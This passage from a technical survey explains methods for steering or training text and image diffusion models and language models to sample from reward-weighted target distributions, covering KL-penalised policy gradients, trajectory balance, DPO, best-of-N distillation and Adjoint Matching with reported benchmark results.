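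This is provably the limit of sample-based guidance as the reward becomes infinitely strong. The method therefore isn't designed to sample from the weighted target at any finite β, although a softer version replaces the single best image with a weighted average. The method ranked first in 29 of 36 comparisons with best-of-N and sequential Monte Carlo. Compared with the latest sample-based guidance, it reached 1.3 times the ImageReward score and ran 1.6 times as fast.

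### Diffusion models of text

Some language models generate text by diffusion, commonly by starting from a sequence of masks and replacing them with tokens over many steps, in any order. The value function is defined as before, with partly masked text in place of the noisy image, and particles, trees and step-by-step rejection still work. Shortcuts that rely on averages and gradients don't, because tokens are discrete and have no intermediate values.

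A program can instead fill all the remaining masks at once from the network's predictions and score the result. But the network predicts each position separately, so if the missing words are equally likely to be "hot tea" or "cold beer", independent draws produce "hot beer" a quarter of the time. Guidance also takes a different form. The trust-region method, for example, adds a learned bias to the logits from which the network computes its token probabilities.

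The final reward can be hard to predict from early denoising steps. Madhow and colleagues asked LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C. Each correct initial earns a third of a point. The model may not place the first sentence's full stop until the last step, so the sampler has to predict where sentences will begin. The following table gives the compute used relative to one ordinary response.

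| Method | Average reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Exact rejection at each step, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Learned baselines, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |

The learned baselines nearly match exact rejection with an eighth of the computation. Their rewards exceed those of best-of-2 by less than the margin of error, but they use 20% less computation, not counting the training of the value function for this one prompt. In another test, Madhow and colleagues trained on 410 prompts for polite refusals and evaluated on 102 others. The method still gave higher rewards than best-of-N for the same computation.

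Jain and colleagues applied their tree search to MDLM, a smaller masked model, and rewarded text that a classifier judged grammatical. For each of 15 prompts, they generated three completions of 64 tokens. The tree search found the highest rewards at large budgets and kept the completions varied, while FK steering produced more repetitive text. The tree search worked best when each node took the highest value among its children instead of the average, but it then searches for the highest-reward text rather than sampling from the weighted target.

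## Training a language model to sample from the target

To make a model's ordinary samples follow the target, training has to minimise some measure of the distance between the model q and the target σ. Methods differ mainly in which measure they minimise and where their training samples come from.

| Method | Minimises | Training samples | Treatment of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with a KL penalty | KL(model‖target) | Current model | Drops out |
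| Distributional policy gradient | KL(target‖model) | Current model, reweighted | Needs an estimate |
| Fine-tuning on filtered samples | KL(target‖model) | Base model, after rejection | Drops out |
| Trajectory balance | Squared log-ratio of model to target | Any source | Learned, or estimated from a batch |
| Direct preference optimisation | Error in predicting people's choices between two answers | Any labelled pairs | Cancels |

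### Reverse KL: policy gradients with a penalty

Maximising expected reward minus β·KL(q‖p0) is the same as minimising the reverse KL to σ, by the identity derived earlier. The gradient of that objective is

∇J = E_q[(r(x) − β·log(q(x)/p0(x)))·∇log q(x)]

The program draws answers from the current model and computes each one's reward minus the penalty. It then makes answers that score above average more likely and the rest less likely. Subtracting the average reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its expected value, because E_q[∇log q(x)] is zero for any distribution q. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the average. GRPO draws a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Both limit each update by clipping the ratio of new to old token probabilities. Power-RLOO, which Talwar and colleagues used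 for the power distribution, also follows a policy gradient of the reverse KL.

The penalty is easy to get wrong in code. The average of log(q/p0) over samples from q is a correct estimate of the divergence, but a program that differentiates this average while treating the samples as fixed gets an expected gradient of zero. Many programs instead use p0/q − log(p0/q) − 1, which has the same average and is never negative. Differentiating it in the same way gives the gradient of KL(p0‖q), the divergence with q and p0 swapped. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports such a swap for a variance-reduced estimate in recent use. With the swapped penalty, the optimum is proportional to p0(x)/(c − r(x)) for some constant c, not to p0(x)·exp(r(x)/β). In the two-token example with β = 1, BY would get probability 0.54 instead of 0.5. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025)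 found that set-ups with biased gradients can make training unstable or cause it to collapse, and that unbiased ones produced better models both on the training domain and outside it.

### Why training settles on a few solutions

Suppose a model gives a common correct solution probability 0.30, a rare correct solution 0.03 and a wrong answer 0.67, and training adjusts one score (logit) per answer. Without a penalty, the policy gradient changes each answer's score at a rate of q(x) times its reward minus the average reward. At the start, that is 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.201 for the common solution and 0.03 × 0.67 = 0.020 for the rare one. The common solution's score rises ten times as fast because the model samples it ten times as often, though both are correct. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the common solution has probability 0.982 and the rare one 0.008, and the ratio between them has grown from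 10 to 1 to about 128 to 1.

The KL penalty works against this. At β = 0.1, the rare solution's reward after the penalty would now be 1.14, compared with 0.88 for the common one. But the correction depends on sampling the rare solution, and 94% of groups of eight answers wouldn't contain it. The target is still the fixed point of training, with odds of 10 to 1, but a run of a few hundred updates may end long before reaching it. Kruszewski and colleagues add that the reward's share of the gradient grows as 1/β, so as β shrinks, the pull towards high reward increasingly dominates, even when the target is diverse.

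*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the model's probability of the outcome. The program must hold that probability fixed when differentiating, because the objective would otherwise be constant. In the example, the rare solution's score then rises faster than the common one's, and training ends with each solution at probability 0.5. This removes the collapse but also erases the base model's preference for the common solution, unless a KL penalty restores it.

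Some researchers keep the policy gradient but reverse the direction of the penalty to KL(p0‖q), which becomes large if the model stops writing something that the base model would write. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with this penalty solved problems in several styles and improved on both pass@1 and pass@k, while those trained with the usual penalty used a single style and got worse on pass@k. On unfamiliar kinds of problem, the models trained with the usual penalty solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training.

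*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite ranking in mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, and suggests that the reversed penalty kept the outputs more random than was useful. The quality of the base model may matter. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserves diversity but somewhat reduces training accuracy. On this account, staying close to the base model helps generalisation if that model is capable but slows learning if it is weak.

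### Forward KL: reweighting the model's own samples

The forward KL averages over samples from σ, which are not available. Importance weights turn it into an average over samples from the model:

∇KL(σ‖q) = −E_σ[∇log q(x)] = −E_q[(σ(x)/q(x))·∇log q(x)]

Distributional policy gradient (DPG) methods use this formula, usually subtracting 1 from the ratio to reduce noise. The ratio contains Z, so the program has to estimate Z from samples. For a pass-or-fail check, Z is the pass rate.

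In the example, suppose the target is the base model conditional on a correct answer, which gives the common solution probability 0.909 and the rare one 0.091. When the model has collapsed to 0.982 and 0.008, the ratio of target to model probability is 0.93 for the common solution and about 12 for the rare one. Each rare sample therefore gets a strong upward push, which fades as the model approaches the target, where all the ratios equal 1. However, the gradient is noisy because it depends on occasional samples with large weights, and a solution that the model has stopped producing altogether still gets no push.

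Kruszewski and colleagues train on a family of divergences between the forward and reverse KL. They replace the ratio with (σ/q)^(1−a) and clip large values. Setting a = 0 gives the forward KL, and values close to 1 approach the plain policy gradient. With a = 0.5, the rare solution's weight falls from about 12 to 3.4. They tested this in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs, and measured coverage as the share of theorems with at least one valid proof in 256 attempts. Low values of a gave the highest coverage of all the methods they compared, while high values gave the best results on a single attempt.

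In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate the forward KL within each group of answers. They turn the group's rewards into probabilities proportional to exp(reward/temperature), and turn the model's average log probability per token into probabilities in the same way. They add the squared difference between the two sets to GRPO's loss. On hard optimisation puzzles such as route planning, solution quality rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%, and from 38.4% to 43.1% when the puzzles came as images. The gain in mathematics was 2.0%. The method is looser than DPG because it samples the group from the model without importance weights and leaves the base model out of the group's target. Without the base model in the target, training on this term alone would push equally good answers towards equal probability per token.

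### Trajectory balance: a loss for samples of any origin

If the model matches the target, then for every answer x

log q(x) = log p0(x) + r(x)/β − log Z

Trajectory balance measures how far each answer is from satisfying this equation. With an adjustable number log Z_θ in place of the unknown log Z, the loss for one answer is

L(x) = (log Z_θ + log q(x) − log p0(x) − r(x)/β)²

If the loss is zero for every answer, q(x) equals p0(x)φ(x)/Z_θ. The probabilities of q sum to one, so Z_θ must equal Z and q must equal σ. Since Z differs between prompts, a network usually predicts log Z_θ from the prompt.

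This argument holds however often the program draws each answer, as long as every possible answer has some chance of appearing. The squared errors are all zero at the target, so any average of them is zero there too. A KL divergence, by contrast, is an average over one particular distribution, so samples from elsewhere need reweighting. With the squared errors, the answers may come from an older version of the model, a different model, a search procedure or a person. This guarantee covers only the minimum, so the source of the samples does affect the result if the model can't represent the target or if training stops early.

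In the two-token example, with the base model as q and log Z_θ = 0, the error is −1.386 for BY and zero for the other outputs. Training on BY raises both its probability and log Z_θ. The larger log Z_θ then gives the other outputs positive errors, and training lowers their probabilities until BY reaches 0.5.

The loss comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which researchers first developed to sample structured objects such as molecules in proportion to a reward. The name comes from picturing probability as a fluid. An amount Z enters at the empty text and divides at every token, and p0(x)φ(x) of it should reach each finished text x.

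A program can avoid learning Z by drawing K answers to the same prompt and using the average of log p0(x) + r(x)/β − log q(x) over them as its estimate of log Z. The loss is then the variance of this quantity across the answers, which is zero when every answer gives the same value. When the answers come from the current model, the expected value of the estimate is log Z minus the reverse KL to the target. The estimate therefore starts too low (0.277 instead of 0.470 in the two-token example) and becomes correct as the model approaches the target.

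With fresh samples from the model, trajectory balance is closely related to the penalised policy gradient. The gradient of the squared error is twice the error times ∇log q(x), and its average over q is exactly twice the gradient of the reverse KL. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence for their method. The two approaches differ only when the samples come from another source.

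### Preference pairs: cancelling Z

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on people's choices between pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It solves the formula for the target for the reward:

r(x) = β·log(σ(x)/p0(x)) + β·log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels between two answers x and x′ to the same prompt:

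r(x) − r(x′) = β·log(σ(x)/p0(x)) − β·log(σ(x′)/p0(x′))

The standard model of preferences assumes that a person prefers x to x′ with probability s(r(x) − r(x′)), where s(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). DPO replaces σ with the language model q and maximises the probability of the recorded choices. In the two-token example, BY's reward exceeds BX's by log 4, so people would prefer BY 80% of the time. With β = 1, DPO fits these choices exactly when BY is four times as likely as BX, which is also their ratio under the target.

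Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) note in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* that DPO has the same optimum as the penalised objective asymptotically, that is, with enough data. The condition matters because the loss constrains only the ratios between answers that people compared. If all the data compare BX with BY, a model that gives BY probability 0.04, BX 0.01 and AX 0.95 also minimises the loss. A second problem arises when every recorded choice favours the same answer. The loss then keeps falling as the ratio grows, and β no longer determines where the ratio should stop. Online versions reduce the first problem by collecting new pairs from the model as it changes.

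### Where GFlowNet fine-tuning of language models began

*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of fine-tuning. It used a variant of trajectory balance that compares different beginnings of the same text. The model can stop after any token, so each beginning is also a possible finished text with its own target density. Dividing the equation for one beginning by the equation for another cancels Z.

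In the paper's simplest test, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had to generate a random integer between 0 and 100. The original model produced some numbers far more often than others, and its KL divergence from the uniform distribution was 3.37. GFlowNet fine-tuning reduced this to 9.75·10⁻⁵. After PPO training, the model produced mostly valid numbers, but their distribution was still highly skewed.

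The result shows that a language model can learn a prescribed distribution almost perfectly. It is weaker evidence against PPO as an algorithm, because PPO's reward was the same for every valid number and so did not favour making their probabilities equal. A penalised policy gradient with β = 1 and a reward of −log p0(x) for valid numbers would have the uniform distribution as its optimum. Hu and colleagues point out that supervised training would solve this task, since exact samples from the target are available.

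In the reasoning experiments, the target is the distribution of hidden reasoning given a known answer. In one task, the same model classified sentences from film reviews as subjective or objective. It learned to write a short rationale before answering, and a majority vote over ten rationales gave the final label. All figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Labelled examples | Examples in the prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | GFlowNet | GFlowNet, then supervised |
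|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| 20 | 61.8 | 69.1 | 81.1 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 87.7 | 89.9 |

The method helps most when labels are scarce, and its advantage over supervised fine-tuning has disappeared at 50 examples.

In the arithmetic task, the model had to add and subtract several numbers. It could call a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time, so it had to plan the intermediate steps. Training used 1,000 problems with answers and 50 worked solutions, all with three or four numbers.

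| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO found high-reward texts that were not valid calculator calls. The reward was the base model's own probability for the reasoning and answer together, which was a poor guide to good reasoning. Hu and colleagues argue that matching the whole distribution protects against such a reward, because the model can't put all its probability on one spurious text. The difference may also come from the training data. The 50 worked solutions went into the GFlowNet's replay buffer, a store of past texts that training can revisit, whereas PPO learns from fresh samples. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the objective from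 the effect of access to good examples.

Years before the current interest in sharpened sampling, Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL as a GFlowNet to sample one-sentence continuations of a prompt from a power distribution. At low temperatures, it produced more probable sentences than diverse beam search, the strongest baseline. With five times the computation, the beam search produced sentences of comparable probability, but they were still less varied than the GFlowNet's.

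### Larger models and faster training

Bartoldson and colleagues save time by training on old samples, which trajectory balance allows. Ordinary reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and training on them, so each step has to wait for the other. In their system, TBA, several processors continuously generate answers with slightly outdated copies of the model, while another processor trains the model on the stored answers using the variance form of trajectory balance.

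On GSM8K, TBA raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.3% to 54.6% in 82 minutes on four processors. It was nearly 50 times as fast as the only method of comparable accuracy, a variant of PPO. It was also 1.5 times as fast as an asynchronous version of online DPO built for speed, and 1.8% more accurate. On summaries of Reddit posts, its win rate under a separate reward model was 86%, the same as PPO's and one point higher than online DPO's.

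Some of the speed-up in red-teaming comes from extra hardware. Training a Llama attack model took 5.7 hours on eight processors, compared with 37.4 hours on one for the earlier GFlowNet method, so total processor time rose. With GPT-2, training took 1.7 hours on four processors instead of 11.9 on one, which reduced total processor time, but the attacks were less varied (the average distance between prompts was 0.42 instead of 0.65).

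*FlowRL* (Zhu and colleagues) applies trajectory balance to long mathematical reasoning, using a small network to learn log Z. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces that network with an average over the group of answers. The following table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per question.

| Base model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
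|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.5 | – | 75.8 | diverged | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.3 | – | 82.4 | diverged | 83.4 |

FlowRL's headline gains of 10.0 points over GRPO and 5.1 over PPO are for the 32B model. At 7B, the gains are 3.2 and 3.7 points. FlowRL and GFlowRL report identical baseline scores at 7B, so Liu and colleagues probably reused them instead of repeating the runs. On the largest model, GFlowRL scores about one point higher after 30 training steps than GRPO does after 100.

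Both papers measure diversity by using another language model to rate how different the solutions are. On a scale from 1 to 5, Liu and colleagues report 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL. Even differences this large need not mean that the model solves more problems when given several attempts. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, FlowRL beat PPO by 2.3 points on average accuracy and by 1.8 points on the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. If the extra variety had helped FlowRL solve many new problems, the second gap should have been wider than the first.

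### The objective or the data?

The squared error itself is unlikely to explain these gains. FlowRL and GFlowRL train on recent answers from the model, where the expected gradient of trajectory balance matches that of the reverse KL. Li and colleagues likewise write that FlowRL remains prone to mode-seeking.

When Liu and colleagues replaced FlowRL's learned log Z with random noise, average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%, which fits this reading. This is expected, because adding a constant to the error does not change the expected gradient on fresh samples. The learned network was acting as a noisy baseline, and it seems to have been harmful, since 55 of FlowRL's 421 training steps had gradient norms above a million.

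Much of GFlowRL's advantage over FlowRL comes from clipping, which limits the size of the errors. Without it, GFlowRL's accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.0%, a loss of 3.9 points from its 5.3-point lead. Liu and colleagues also report that the plain variance loss barely improved on the untrained model. Yet that loss has the same gradient as a squared error around the group's average, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained successfully with it. The difference in results must come from other parts of the training method, such as how it handles length or outdated samples.

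Both methods divide log(q/p0) by the number of tokens to keep gradients stable, which makes the target depend on answer length. If all answers have L tokens, the loss is zero when q(x) is proportional to p0(x)·exp(L·r(x)/β). Liu and colleagues use β = 1/8, so among 1,000-token answers a correct one would have e⁸⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of a wrong one. In practice, the target is the base model's distribution conditional on a correct answer. Similar answer lengths remove any preference between long and short answers, but the target is still far sharper than the stated β suggests, contrary to Liu and colleagues' argument that the division then has no effect. None of these papers compares trajectory balance with a policy gradient aimed at the same target, so their results can't be attributed to the choice of loss.

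The evidence favours old samples for speed more than for quality. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the share of training answers that came from the most recent batch. For summaries, the preference rate was 67% with a share of 0.4, 82% with 0.5 and 80% with 0.6. Arithmetic was more sensitive to the share, so they used 0.95. In FlowRL, answers are only slightly outdated, but removing the importance weights that correct for this lowered accuracy from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO. So a model can in theory learn from samples from any source, but this does not fully hold in short training runs. Old samples seem most valuable when they contain successes that the current model would rarely find, as the worked solutions in Hu and colleagues' buffer did.

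### Training on filtered samples and on best-of-N winners

Filtered fine-tuning samples many answers from the model, keeps those that pass a checker, and trains the model on them as ordinary text. The kept answers are exact samples from the base model conditional on passing, so maximising their likelihood minimises the forward KL to that distribution without Z or importance weights. Kruszewski and colleagues show that DPG reduces to this method when all the samples come from the base model and stay fixed. For a soft weight with a known upper bound, rejection sampling can supply the training examples in the same way.

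A prompt with a pass rate of 1% needs about 100 answers for each training example. Hard prompts therefore contribute few examples unless the program keeps sampling until each prompt has enough. Developers often repeat the procedure, using the improved model to write the next batch. A solution that is missing from one round's sample becomes less likely in the next, and these losses accumulate. If every round fitted its data perfectly, the target would stay the same and later rounds would just need less computation.

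Best-of-N distillation samples N answers to each prompt and trains a student on the highest-scoring one. A single draw from the student then approximates a draw from the best-of-N distribution. This distribution is also an exponentially weighted target, with the logarithm of the reward percentile as its reward, so a policy gradient could minimize the reverse KL to it, using percentiles estimated from base model samples.

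Distillation can proceed in stages. If a student copies the best-of-4 distribution exactly, the best of four answers from the student follows the base model's best-of-16 distribution. If both rounds use the same number of training examples, they take eight generations per example in total, compared with 16 for a single round of best-of-16. Any solutions that the first student dropped will also be missing from the second round.

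### When training pays for itself

Suppose training costs as much computation as a million base generations. Distilling best-of-16 on 50,000 prompts would use 800,000 of them to write the candidates and leave the equivalent of 200,000 for scoring and gradient updates. If a single answer from the trained model is as good as a best-of-16 answer, each one saves 15 generations. Training has then repaid itself after

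1,000,000 / (16 − 1) ≈ 67,000 answers

The break-even point depends on how good the trained model is. If it still takes the best of four answers from the trained model to match best-of-16, each final answer saves 12 generations and the break-even point rises to about 83,000 answers. If a single answer from the trained model matches only best-of-4 from the frozen model, it saves three generations and the break-even point is about 333,000 answers. A scorer that needs a lot of compute favours training, because best-of-16 also has to score 16 candidates for every answer. A weight that changes after 10,000 answers favours the frozen model, because it would have used only 160,000 generations by then.

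## Training a diffusion or flow model to sample from the target

Training can treat the many small random steps of a diffusion model's stochastic sampler as a process to be steered. The network adds a push at each step, the reward scores only the final image, and every push has a cost. One step of the trained sampler is

x_new = xₜ + Δ·[base drift + s·u(xₜ, t)] + s·√Δ·ξ

where s sets how much noise the sampler adds at time t, and u is the control, the part that training has to learn. With u = 0 this is the base model's sampler. The control shifts the mean of a Gaussian step by s·Δ·u and leaves its variance at s²Δ, so the step's KL divergence from the base step is Δ‖u‖²/2. The quantity to maximise is therefore

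E[r(x)] − β·E[½·Σ Δ·‖u(xₜ, t)‖²]

The best control is the value function's correction, s·∇ log V(xₜ, t), but V is unknown. *Reward Score Matching* argues that many training methods approximate this control and differ mainly in how they estimate the value function's gradient and how strongly they train at each noise level.

### Policy gradients over denoising steps

Because the probability q(x) of a finished image is hard to compute, a policy gradient for a diffusion model works with the Gaussian densities of the denoising steps:

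∇E[r(x)] = E[r(x) · Σ ∇log q(x_new | xₜ)]

The program generates images, scores them and makes every step that led to an above-average image more likely. It needs only the reward's value, not its gradient. Black and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as DDPO, which uses PPO's clipped updates and no KL penalty. Without a penalty, the optimum does not depend on the base model. Fan and colleagues introduced DPOK in the same year, which penalizes the sum of the individual steps' KL divergences.

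That sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the images, because two samplers can produce the same images along different paths. The bound is tight at the optimum, although Venkatraman and colleagues regard it as a source of bias. The path distribution that maximises the penalised objective is p0(path)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Its images follow the target, and its paths to any given image have the same distribution as the base model's, so the two divergences are equal. DPOK's objective can therefore have the weighted target as its optimum, but only if the starting noise has no influence on the final image.

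Newer methods apply GRPO to image models. Flow models usually sample deterministically, which leaves them without step probabilities, so using a policy gradient requires switching to a stochastic sampler that produces the same distribution of images. According to *Flow Sampling* (2026), GRPO and its version for flow models, Flow-GRPO, train the model towards high rewards without explicitly targeting a particular distribution. Adding DPOK's per-step penalty would make the weighted target the goal of training, under the same condition as for DPOK.

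### When the image depends on its starting noise

The sampler draws its starting noise z from a fixed Gaussian, and training changes only the steps that follow. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for each z, the best control weights the base model's images by exp(r/β) and divides by V(z), the average weight for that z. If z influences the final image, V(z) differs between starting points, and images from those with a high V(z) come out too rarely. The last-token shortcut has the same error because it normalises the continuations of A and B separately.

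In the one-dimensional example, the base model produces standard Gaussian numbers, the weight is exp(x), aₜ² + bₜ² = 1 and the target has mean 1. If ρ is the correlation between the starting noise z and the final number, then the base model's output given z has mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². Weighting it by exp(x) raises the mean by 1 − ρ². Averaged over z, the trained model's mean is therefore 1 − ρ², which is too low by ρ².

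| Sampler used in training | Correlation ρ | Mean after training |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic (s = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Constant noise (s = 1) | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Memoryless noise | 0 | 1 |

In the deterministic case each starting point leads to one number, so there is nothing to reweight and training has no effect.

One remedy is to train a second model to correct the starting noise z. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead choose how much noise the sampler adds over time so that the final image is independent of z. They write this memoryless schedule as σ(t)² = 2η(t), where σ(t) is the noise amplitude, not the target density. In the notation used here, it is s² = g², the noise rate of the stochastic sampler described earlier. With the mixture aₜ = 1 − t and bₜ = t, which is common in flow matching, g² = 2t/(1 − t). This rate is infinite at the start of sampling (t = 1), which removes the final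 image's dependence on z, and falls to zero as the image is finished (t = 0).

Some schedules with even more noise also remove the dependence. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only fine-tuning with s² = g² produces a network that works with any sampler, including a deterministic one that adds no noise during generation.

### Relative trajectory balance

For text, trajectory balance compares a model's probability for a finished output with the target. Since that probability is unavailable for an image, Venkatraman and colleagues impose the condition on every path from noise to image:

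Z·q(path) = φ(x)·p0(path)

Here x is the image at the end of the path. Integrating both sides over all paths that end at x gives Z·q(x) = φ(x)·p0(x), so the trained model's images follow the target. If both models start from the same noise distribution, its density cancels. The loss for one path is then

L(path) = (log Z_θ + Σ log [q(x_new | xₜ)/p0(x_new | xₜ)] − log φ(x))²

The weight enters this loss as a plain number, so the scorer can be any program, even one without gradients. The path is fixed data, so training doesn't require differentiating through the sampling process that produced it. If memory is short, the program can compute gradients for only some of the steps. As with text, the path can come from any source. For example, a program can take an image that already scores well, add noise to it step by step and train on the reversed path. With a policy gradient, the model would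 have to generate such an image itself before it could learn from it.

Integrating the condition over everything after the starting noise point z gives V(z) = Z. With a fixed noise distribution, the loss can therefore reach zero everywhere only if all starting points have the same value, which a memoryless process guarantees.

Venkatraman and colleagues first tested relative trajectory balance on a base model that produces a mixture of 25 equally likely Gaussians in the plane. The weight keeps nine of these Gaussians, with relative sizes from 4 to 15. In their plots, relative trajectory balance came close to the target. A policy gradient without a penalty collapsed onto a few modes. With a penalty, it reached more modes but in inaccurate proportions, and it tended to collapse when the penalty coefficient was below 0.3. Guidance that evaluated the weight directly at noisy points was also biased.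 Adding extra noise during training and gradually reducing it to zero substantially improved relative trajectory balance's coverage of the nine modes but did not help the policy gradient.

The comparison may exaggerate the policy gradient's weakness. Venkatraman and colleagues give a formula for it that uses the weight φ itself as the reward. With a penalty coefficient α, the optimum is then proportional to p0(x)·exp(φ(x)/α), which differs from p0(x)φ(x) for every α in this test. Using log φ as the reward and a coefficient of 1 would have given both methods the same target. By the same algebra as for text, the expected gradient of relative trajectory balance on fresh samples is twice the gradient of the reverse KL between paths.

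For images, they fine-tuned unconditional models towards single classes, using a classifier's probability for the class as the weight. They trained about 3% as many parameters as the base model has. The table gives averages over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. FID is the Fréchet inception distance from real images of the class, and diversity is the average distance between image features.

| Method | Log probability of the class | FID (lower is better) | Diversity |
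|---|---|---|---|
| DPS guidance, no training | −3.60 | 0.74 | 0.274 |
| Policy gradient without penalty (as in DDPO) | about 0 | 1.77 | 0.158 |
| Policy gradient with penalty (as in DPOK) | −2.44 | 0.53 | 0.242 |
| Relative trajectory balance | −2.16 | 0.47 | 0.244 |

Results differ greatly between training with and without a tie to the base model. Trajectory balance's lead over the penalised policy gradient is small compared with the variation between classes (the standard deviation of FID is about 0.15 for both). Trajectory balance has the highest diversity of the trained models, but guidance has higher diversity still because the images it produces stay close to the base model's.

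The log probabilities also suggest that neither penalised model is near its target. If a tenth of the base model's images belong to each class, the target's average log probability cannot be below log 0.1, or −2.30, and it is close to zero when the classifier is confident. An average of −2.16 is barely above the minimum. This problem does not arise on handwritten digits, where trajectory balance reached −0.17.

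With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a reward model of human preferences, trajectory balance matched or exceeded DPOK's reward and generally stayed below DDPO's. Trajectory balance and DPOK, the two penalised methods, kept more variety than DDPO. Venkatraman and colleagues also fine-tuned a masked diffusion model to fill in the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. Similarity to the original sentences, measured by BERTScore, was 0.092 with prompting, 0.156 with fine-tuning and 0.182 with supervised training on 50 times as many examples. The fine-tuned model's sentences were still poor, and some were repetitive because the scorer gave repetition a high likelihood. In simulated locomotion, where the base model proposes a robot's actions and the weight favours actions with a high estimated return, trajectory balance came within 5% of the best competitor on six of nine tasks.

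### Adjoint Matching

Many image rewards are neural networks, so a program can compute how each pixel affects the score. Policy gradients and trajectory balance do not use this information. Differentiating the reward through the whole chain of denoising steps uses it directly, but takes a lot of memory and can be unstable. Adjoint Matching turns the problem into a regression, and each update takes four operations.

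1. Generate images with the current model and memoryless noise, and store the paths.
2. For each finished image, compute ℓ(0) = ∇r(x)/β.
3. Carry this vector back along the path, from the image to the noise:

   ℓ(t + Δ) = ℓ(t) + Δ·Jᵀ·ℓ(t)

   where J is the matrix of derivatives of the base sampler's drift at that point.
4. Train the control u(xₜ, t) to predict g·ℓ(t) by least squares, treating the paths and ℓ as fixed.

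The vector ℓ(t), called the lean adjoint, estimates how a small change in the noisy image would affect the final reward if the base drift alone carried the image forward. The full derivative also includes terms for how that change would affect the control the trained model later applies and the penalty on that control. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that these terms average to zero at the optimum, and therefore omit them. This reduces the computation per update and can reduce noise. They also prove that the best control is the only stationary point of the expected loss.

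In the example with weight exp(x), the drift's derivative is aₜ′/aₜ, so ℓ(t) = aₜ on every path. This is exactly the gradient of log V, and one path would be enough to learn it. In the earlier example with a weight concentrated near m, scoring the predicted clean image gave a gradient ten times too strong at ᾱ = 0.1. Adjoint Matching's average regression target equals this gradient in the first update, when the paths come from the base model. As the model moves towards m, the reward gradients at its finished images shrink, and the average settles at the correct value.

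Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on a text-to-image flow model, using ImageReward multiplied by a constant λ as the reward. They mainly compared it with DRaFT-K, which differentiates the reward through the last K denoising steps and relies on early stopping to stay near the base model. All methods trained for roughly the same time. The table gives results for deterministic sampling after training. ClipScore measures how well images match the prompt, and HPSv2 measures human preference.

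| Method | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Differentiating through all steps, λ = 12,500 | 29.3 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At the higher λ, Adjoint Matching has the same HPSv2 score as DRaFT-1, within the margin of error, and retains much more diversity. Its samples are about as diverse as DRaFT-40's and match the prompt better. Every method with a large gain in HPSv2 loses a substantial part of the base model's diversity.

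The experiment gives little evidence about whether the model converges to the target. Multiplying the reward by λ corresponds to β = 1/λ, so at λ = 12,500 a difference of 0.01 in ImageReward changes the relative odds of two images by a factor of e¹²⁵. A model that matched this target would return almost only the highest-scoring images for each prompt. The remaining variety in the images therefore probably comes from stopping training long before the optimum, as it does for DRaFT.

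### A deterministic variant

Training is slow because memoryless noise is extremely strong in the first steps and because carrying ℓ back through a large network takes time. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) remove the noise in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*. They add a control to the velocity of a deterministic flow and penalise the control's size directly. They state that the result is not exactly the weighted target.

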